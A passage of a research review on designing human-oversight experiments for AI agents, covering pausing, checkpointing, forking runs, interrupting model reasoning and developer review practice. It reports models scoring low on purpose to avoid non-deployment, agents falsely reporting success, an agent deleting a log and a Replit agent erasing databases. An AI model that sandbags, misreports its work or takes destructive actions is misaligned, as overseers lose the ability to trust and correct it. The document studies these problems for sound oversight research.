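According to Bakdash and colleagues, the sensitivity scores used the same rule. This could favour SAGAT, because a study that scores ten questions separately has ten chances to find a difference. Even if two displays were equally good, ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one significant difference 40% of the time. Part of the rise from 85.5% to 94% may have the same cause, since Endsley's intended procedure requires separate scores.

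The figures on disturbance are stronger evidence. If both methods were equally disruptive, a gap as large as 0 of 11 studies against 6 of 15 would appear only about 2% of the time. But Bakdash and colleagues, who did not examine these studies in detail, point out that Endsley treated a non-significant result as no effect. In a study of 24 people, a correlation of 0.33 can be non-significant even though the true value could be anywhere from slightly below zero to 0.65. Freezing may therefore have small or moderate effects that the 11 studies failed to detect.

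Later work supports parts of both positions. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate link between awareness and performance, closer to the lower estimate. *Measuring Situation Awareness* still recommends SAGAT as the best current method, although much of its evidence comes from Endsley's own reviews.

### Why a person does not resume as a program does

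A program restored from a complete saved state continues as if it had never been paused, but a person has to remember what they were doing, what they were about to do, and what they were worried about. Psychologists call the delay before someone resumes an interrupted task the resumption lag.

Erik Altmann and Gregory Trafton published measurements of this recovery in 2007, based on more than 13,000 interruptions of a complex task. People responded most slowly just after an interruption, then sped up smoothly over the first ten responses, or about 15 seconds.

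This does not necessarily contradict Endsley's finding that freezes leave performance unchanged. Three freezes in a half-hour session would affect about 45 seconds, or 2.5% of the session, which would hardly change a score for the whole session. The effect could be much more serious for an overseer, because an agent that acts five times a second takes 75 actions in 15 seconds, and one of them may be the action the experiment is designed to test.

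Researchers could reduce the problem by keeping forbidden actions out of the first moments after a freeze. Durso and colleagues similarly put none of their planned mistakes in the first two minutes of a scenario. Researchers should also run some sessions without freezes to check whether the questions change how often the overseer intervenes. Another option is to end the session at the freeze so that the overseer never has to resume, but each session then provides only one set of answers.

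Overseers need more help resuming a run after a longer break. Durso and colleagues began each scenario with the kind of briefing that controllers receive when they take over a position, covering the traffic, the equipment and any faults. An overseer who returns to a saved run the next day would need a similar briefing, and every overseer in the experiment should get the same version.

The resumption lag matters when a pause takes the overseer's attention away from the task, as a questionnaire does. If the environment stops while the overseer studies the agent's proposed action, they are still working on the same task, so the pause doesn't interrupt them.

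Questioning the overseer is much easier when it is an AI. The researcher can copy its saved context, question the copy, and then delete it. The original continues with none of the questions in its context, so the researcher can ask as many as the budget allows.

### Thinking time that real use may not allow

SAGAT hides the operator's displays during a pause. In most oversight experiments, the overseer can still see their displays and uses the pause to think, so they may have more time than they would in real use.

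Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, studied an oversight task that they describe as having no direct time pressure. In four workshops, 12 people with grading experience checked marks that an AI system had given to students' answers, then discussed the work and designed an interface for it on paper. The marks stayed the same while people read, and a late correction was as good as an early one.

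However, the participants did have a time limit of 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's, but later decided that this was inefficient and that they could not finish. They then proposed checking only certain answers, such as those with full marks, those with no marks, and those where a few missing points would make a student fail.

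One feature in the resulting designs lets the overseer set an answer aside and regrade it at any time. This works because grading can be delayed. The feature would be little help in supervising an agent whose next action depends on the last one, unless the environment paused. Faas and colleagues caution that fields with real-time interventions, such as aviation, may have different requirements.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its work without checking it carefully. Under time pressure, the interviewees prioritized finishing the task over understanding how the AI had produced the result. One said, "I just need to get it done, even if it is lower quality." Another said that when very busy they might not notice that they had stopped thinking about the output. The interviewees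 also checked less when the stakes were low or the AI had done well before.

These accounts suggest that a pause may change what an overseer checks as well as how quickly they work. An overseer with plenty of time may try to understand an agent's plan, but in a hurry may check only that the result looks finished. If so, a researcher could not predict real-time performance by timing careful reviews and calculating how many would fit in the time available.

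Neither study can show how large this effect is, or even that time pressure causes it. Each involved only 12 people, and the findings come from what they said about their work. Faas and colleagues do not report how many wrong marks their participants caught, and the participants did the task only briefly, with no previous experience of AI grading. The people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed were recalling past events, and said they did not always notice their lapses. They were also hurrying because of their own workloads, which may affect people differently from an environment that changes while they think. Dissanayake and colleagues then ran an experiment on 36 people supervising a coding agent, but it compared kinds of error in the agent's work rather than levels of time pressure.

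A direct test would need only a small change to the grading task. Researchers could insert known errors into the 82 marks, give one group of graders 20 minutes and another two hours, and compare how many errors each group missed. To study a moving environment, they could also make each mark final after 15 seconds.

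## Coding and computer-use agents

The files that a coding agent edits stay as they are while the overseer decides, as the students' marks did in the grading study, but commands keep running and websites keep changing. A computer is therefore partly a synchronous environment and partly a real-time one. Unlike an Atari emulator, it has no single function that moves everything forward by one step.

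A program called a harness connects the language model to the computer. It sends the model the conversation so far, runs the commands the model outputs, and returns the results.

Suppose an agent is converting a shop's customer records to a new format. It has written a script and started a 30-second command that rewrites the files. Next it will load the new records into an open Python session to check them, and then send a mailing list to an outside newsletter website. Five seconds into the command, the overseer notices that the script drops every customer without a phone number, and presses pause.

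### Pausing halfway through a command

The simplest kind of pause stops the harness from calling the model. The agent makes no new decisions, but the command it already started keeps running, and 25 seconds later all the files are wrong.

A stop button may not stop a command that is already running. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) pressed Ctrl-C during a 30-second command in a harness Joshi had designed. The harness immediately reported that the command had been "aborted before completion", but in all three attempts the command ran to the end and took effect.

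Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, found the same fault in widely used agent frameworks, which are toolkits for building harnesses. Khan tested six frameworks with small programs that contained no language model. In all five Python frameworks, a tool running on a separate thread could finish its action after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. Tools written in Python's asynchronous style stopped properly in the three frameworks where Khan tested them. In three frameworks, the action also went ahead after the program had reported a timeout, and a fourth reported the timeout only once the action was complete. These tests show that the fault exists but do not measure how often it happens in real use.

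An experimenter's log should therefore record when the action really ended, and not only when the harness reported the stop.

Guo and colleagues' system waits for running commands to finish, so it would save a consistent state, but 25 seconds late. An operating system can also freeze a process at any moment, so a researcher could stop the conversion with some files changed and others untouched. Freezing works well for a local command, but if the command is connected to a website, the site may time out and close the connection.

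After a crash, nobody knows whether the last command took effect. Joshi's harness records each action that could change something before starting it. If no result is on record after a crash, the harness tells the model that the outcome is unknown and to check before repeating the action.

### What each way of saving leaves out

Suppose the overseer misses the mistake, and the agent converts the files, loads them into the Python session and sends the mailing list. A researcher then wants to return to the moment before the conversion and try another overseer.

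Saving only the conversation takes few resources, and the frameworks LangGraph and CrewAI save roughly that, plus a record of the task's progress. But restoring the conversation doesn't restore the files. For example, if an agent runs a script that converts files to a new format after the save, the restored history ends before the conversion, but the files are still in the new format. The agent then runs the script again on files it wasn't meant to read.

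Saving only the files, for example with the version-control program Git, causes the opposite problem. Restoring them puts the old records back on disk, but the Python session still holds the new ones, which are missing customers. If the agent saves its work from that session, it overwrites the good files with bad ones. *DeltaBox* therefore treats files and the memory of running programs as a pair that a system must save and restore together.

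A tool that saves both files and conversation can still restore them to mismatched points. The coding assistant Cline lets the user restore either one alone. Hermes, another agent, restores the chosen files but undoes only the latest turn of the conversation.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, measured how often such faults occur. They ran an agent on 347 tasks in each of five systems, restored one randomly chosen saved state per run, and checked for differences that could affect the task's outcome. The figures are numbers of runs out of 347:

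| System | What it saves | Something needed later was missing | Parts came from different moments | The rerun took a different course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Conversation and progress | 300 | 0 | 228 |
| CrewAI | Conversation and progress | 328 | 0 | 276 |
| Hermes | Files, part of the conversation | 254 | 240 | 220 |
| Cline | Files and conversation, separately | 284 | 249 | 275 |
| E2B | The whole virtual machine | 0 | 0 | 175 |

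The systems saved at different moments, so small differences between their results mean little. But the zeros for E2B are strong evidence that saving the whole machine solves the problems inside it.

Undo actions like those Guo and colleagues use for databases can't take back an email that a newsletter website has sent to its mailing list and customers have already read.

The restored agent may also repeat actions it took before the restore. Many services recognise a repeated request by its reference number, but a language model may write the request slightly differently the second time. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, tested this with a simulated bank. After a restore, the agent made up a new reference number and paid again in all ten trials, but it never paid twice in ten runs without a restore. For an oversight experiment, the safest solution is to replace outside websites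 with simulated ones that the researcher can save with the rest of the environment, as ARE does with its simulated phone.

Frameworks also differ in how they resume a run. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested five and found that no two behaved alike. After a crash, some repeated work they had already recorded as complete. LangGraph has a further fault: if a run stops to ask for approval and a researcher answers the same saved request twice, it records the second answer but never uses it. A researcher who compared two overseers by forking the run there, with one approving and the other refusing, could see both branches follow the first answer and wrongly conclude that the overseers made no difference.

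The time needed to restore a state depends heavily on the method. In *DeltaBox*'s tests on software repairs, copying the files back and repeating every earlier command took an average of 14.2 seconds, while E2B took 0.42 seconds and DeltaBox took 0.0019 seconds. The difference would matter little to a person supervising one agent, but 10,000 restores would take 39 hours with the slowest method, 71 minutes with E2B and 19 seconds with DeltaBox.

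### Comparing two overseers from the same state

Forking can greatly reduce the number of runs in an experiment. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time under either of two overseers, A and B. Counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0, the score of one run has a variance of 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25. If the two overseers supervise unrelated runs, the variances add up, and the difference between the scores has a variance of 0.5. If both start from the same saved state, it is

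Var(A − B) = 0.25 + 0.25 − 2 · ρ · 0.25 = 0.5 · (1 − ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. A correlation of 0.8 reduces the variance to 0.1. To estimate the difference between the overseers with a standard error of five percentage points, the researcher needs 0.5 / 0.05² = 200 independent pairs but only 0.1 / 0.05² = 40 forked pairs, a fifth as many.

A correlation of 0.8 is high, though. It means both branches end the same way in 90% of pairs, but fresh sampling from the model can make two branches end differently even if the overseers do the same thing.

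Let q be the chance of success from a particular saved state. If the overseers are equally good and each branch samples independently, then

ρ = Var(q) / 0.25

where Var(q) measures how much the chance differs from one saved state to another. Suppose half the states lead to success 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. Var(q) is then 0.45², or about 0.20, and the correlation is 0.81. If the chances are 70% and 30% instead, the correlation is only 0.16, and the researcher needs 168 pairs. Forking saves a lot of work only when the saved state largely settles the outcome.

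Half the E2B reruns took a different course even though the whole machine was the same, which suggests that such divergence is a practical problem. Setting the model's temperature, which controls its randomness, to zero does not fully solve it. Zheng and colleagues note that rounding differences in graphics processors can still change the model's words.

Forking later in the run raises the correlation but leaves the overseers less to influence. A better method is to reuse the recorded replies until the two overseers make different decisions, and only then sample new ones. If their decisions never differ, the two branches stay identical and add no noise.

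### Finding out why an agent misbehaved

Researchers also restart runs to investigate an agent's motives. The agent-interp-envs project provides environments where they can save a run, resume it, and resample it by having the model write its next step again from the same history.

Suppose an agent deletes a log at step 12. A researcher could restore the run just before that step, sample 100 new replies and count how many delete the log. If 95 do, the agent had probably settled on deleting it before step 12, and the researcher should look for the cause in earlier steps. If only three do, the original deletion was an unlikely choice at that point.

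Resampling shows where a behaviour becomes likely, but the environment may have caused that behaviour. Gerson and Aditya, who have built more than 20 environments for such investigations, recommend situations in which several motives are plausible and the model's training doesn't make the behaviour predictable. The situation should be realistic, with instructions that have one clear meaning and no hint that the model ought to misbehave. In one of their environments, the model has to guess a secret number, but the program's code reveals which file contains it. A model that reads the file may be cheating, or it may be treating the search for the file as the puzzle.

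Gerson and Aditya show how much a confound can matter with a test in which the model learns that it won't be deployed if it scores above 50% in arithmetic. DeepSeek R1, which could score nearly 100%, stayed at or below 50% in about 60% of runs. This looked like self-preservation, but R1's reasoning often treated another sentence in the instructions as a request to score low. That sentence said that the researchers wanted to find out whether the model could be deployed. When Gerson and Aditya removed it and rewrote the document in two different ways, the rate fell to 6.5% with one version and 4.2% with the other. The rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 31.6% to zero.

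They conclude that confusion fully explains the low scores. The evidence for this is good but not conclusive, because both versions also made the threat less prominent. One placed it under a comment telling models to ignore it, and the other moved it to a list of past changes. A model that wanted to be deployed might therefore have paid less attention to the threat. Testing each change separately would settle this.

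None of these environments has an overseer, but the same confound could spoil an oversight experiment. If the agent has misunderstood its instructions, an overseer who explains them may do better than one who blocks every bad action. The experimenter might then wrongly conclude that explanation works against sabotage.

### Systems that let a person step in

*ResearStudio* (Yang and Weng, 2025) describes a research agent that a person can interrupt and correct. One model writes a plan as an ordinary text file, and another carries it out. The user sees each action and file change as it happens, and can pause the agent, edit the plan or the code, run commands and then resume it. Pausing holds back all calls to the models, but a command that has already started would presumably continue, as in the example of the customer records.

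Yang and Weng evaluated the system on GAIA, a set of questions that require research and tool use. They give its average score as 69.7% in one place and 70.9% in another, compared with 67.4% for OpenAI's Deep Research. These scores show that the controls need not make the agent worse at its job. But the agent worked alone throughout, so the test measured only task success, and Yang and Weng acknowledge that they haven't measured how much human intervention helps.

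The system seems suitable for such a study. A typical task takes about 20 minutes and 25 steps, which gives an overseer an average of 48 seconds per step without pauses. An experimenter could put known errors into the agent's code and compare how many of them overseers catch with and without the pause button.

*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a system in which the user and the agent agree on a plan before the agent acts. The user can edit the plan, and later approve or refuse individual actions. The paper suggests that joint planning will help because users know how they want the job done and may be better planners than the agent. It also suggests that a user who knows the plan won't have to watch the agent as closely.

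This last benefit is a hypothesis, and it could be a weakness, because a user who watches less closely may not notice when the agent departs from the plan. Researchers could test this by having the agent depart from an approved plan at known points and comparing how often users notice with and without joint planning.

### Interrupting a model's reasoning

As in the simulations with a token clock, pausing an agent mid-reasoning does no harm if the harness keeps the unfinished text. Problems can arise when the overseer changes something during the pause.

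In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) interrupted models as they worked on mathematics and programming problems. They first let each model solve a problem once to measure how long it reasoned, then cut the reasoning off at points from 10% to 90% of that length and inserted a message. Their main results are for three fairly small open models, Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral Small.

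When the interruption message told models to answer immediately, later interruptions generally produced better answers. After early interruptions, the models often kept reasoning inside the answer, making it up to ten times longer. An overseer who demands an immediate answer may therefore still have to wait for it.

Asking the models to hurry usually shortened their replies, but on harder problems they sometimes abandoned their reasoning and gave a wrong answer. This "panic" accounted for more than 90% of the new errors when the request came 30% of the way through.

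Corrections caused the largest losses. When the researchers changed part of the problem late in the model's work, accuracy fell by up to 60%. The models often doubted the new information or failed to use it. A short added instruction fixed this on two easier sets of mathematics problems, but only partly on harder problems. Training may help more. Schneider and colleagues trained a small Snake-playing model with such interruptions, and it did better when it received new information in the middle of its reasoning.

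These tests had no overseer, and each covered a single question rather than a long task. Larger commercial models may cope better, but the researchers couldn't run the full test on them because the companies' interfaces don't allow inserting text into unfinished reasoning.

The results mean that in an oversight experiment, the same correction may succeed or fail depending on when it arrives. Two equally good overseers could get different scores because one types faster. The experimenter can prevent this by delivering corrections only between steps, or vary the timing deliberately and record it.

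### When developers check an agent's work

Overseers outside the laboratory may rarely interrupt an agent. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who used coding agents. The developers set limits for the agent beforehand, planned the work with it and reviewed the result, but seldom watched it work. When they looked at its log, they mostly skimmed it. Some noticed trouble only because a run was taking unusually long.

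The researchers suggest the developers saw little need to watch the agent because they had split the work into small tasks that it finished quickly. Two developers also said correcting an agent mid-run was inefficient and unreliable, which fits the results on interrupted reasoning. One of them preferred to stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and start again.

The developers talked most about reviewing finished code, which they found laborious. They didn't know the code well because they hadn't written it, and they felt they had to reread all of it after each correction. Many treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done, which is also a risk in joint planning.

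For coding agents, the time needed to review a finished change probably matters more than the time needed to judge a single action. If an agent completes a change in five minutes and the review takes twenty, the agent finishes four changes for every one reviewed, an action ratio of 4:1. The growing pile of unread code puts pressure on the overseer. Researchers can study this without a real-time environment by giving people different amounts of time to review the same code and counting the errors they miss.

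The interviews are weak evidence about oversight in general. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and nobody measured how many mistakes the developers caught. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and agents have since taken on much longer tasks, which weakens the suggested reason for not watching them. Reviewing afterwards is also too late for some mistakes. Dhanorkar and colleagues mention a Replit agent that erased databases.

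### Tasks in which the agent has to wait

Some computer tasks depend on events that the agent can't bring about, such as a reply to an email or a change in a share price. In *SentinelBench, a Benchmark for Long-Running Monitoring Agents*, Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues present 100 such tasks on ten simulated websites. A script makes emails arrive, prices move and songs appear at fixed times, whatever the agent does. In one task, the agent must watch a music feed and like a song when its lyrics mention a subway.

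In 20 of the tasks, the event never happens, and the agent passes only if it is still watching at the end. This catches agents that report success just before time runs out. The program checks the website's database to decide whether a task succeeded, rather than relying on the agent's report.

Maldaner and colleagues tested three models with two waiting tools. One made the agent sleep for a chosen number of seconds and then look again. The other checked the page every second and called the model only if something new had appeared. Success rates ranged from 46% for GPT-4o with the sleep tool to 75% for GPT-5.4 with the page-checking tool.

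A single setting controls the speed of events, and the researchers used it to raise the maximum task length from 10 minutes to 40. GPT-5.4's median cost per task rose from $1.17 to $4.65 with the sleep tool, but only from $0.23 to $0.48 with the page-checking tool. The agent completed 56 of the longer tasks with the sleep tool and 69 with the page-checking tool.

SentinelBench has no overseer, but it would be easy to add one who approves each action. Its events run in real time, so they would continue during a review and preserve the time pressure. However, the current tasks would carry little penalty for a slow overseer because the events leave lasting changes, such as a song that is still there a minute later.

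Maldaner and colleagues mention a harder kind of task that they haven't yet included, such as buying a share if its price dips below $500. If the dip lasted 30 seconds and the overseer needed 60, the approval would come too late. If the environment ran at a quarter of the speed, the dip would last two minutes and the overseer would have a minute to spare.
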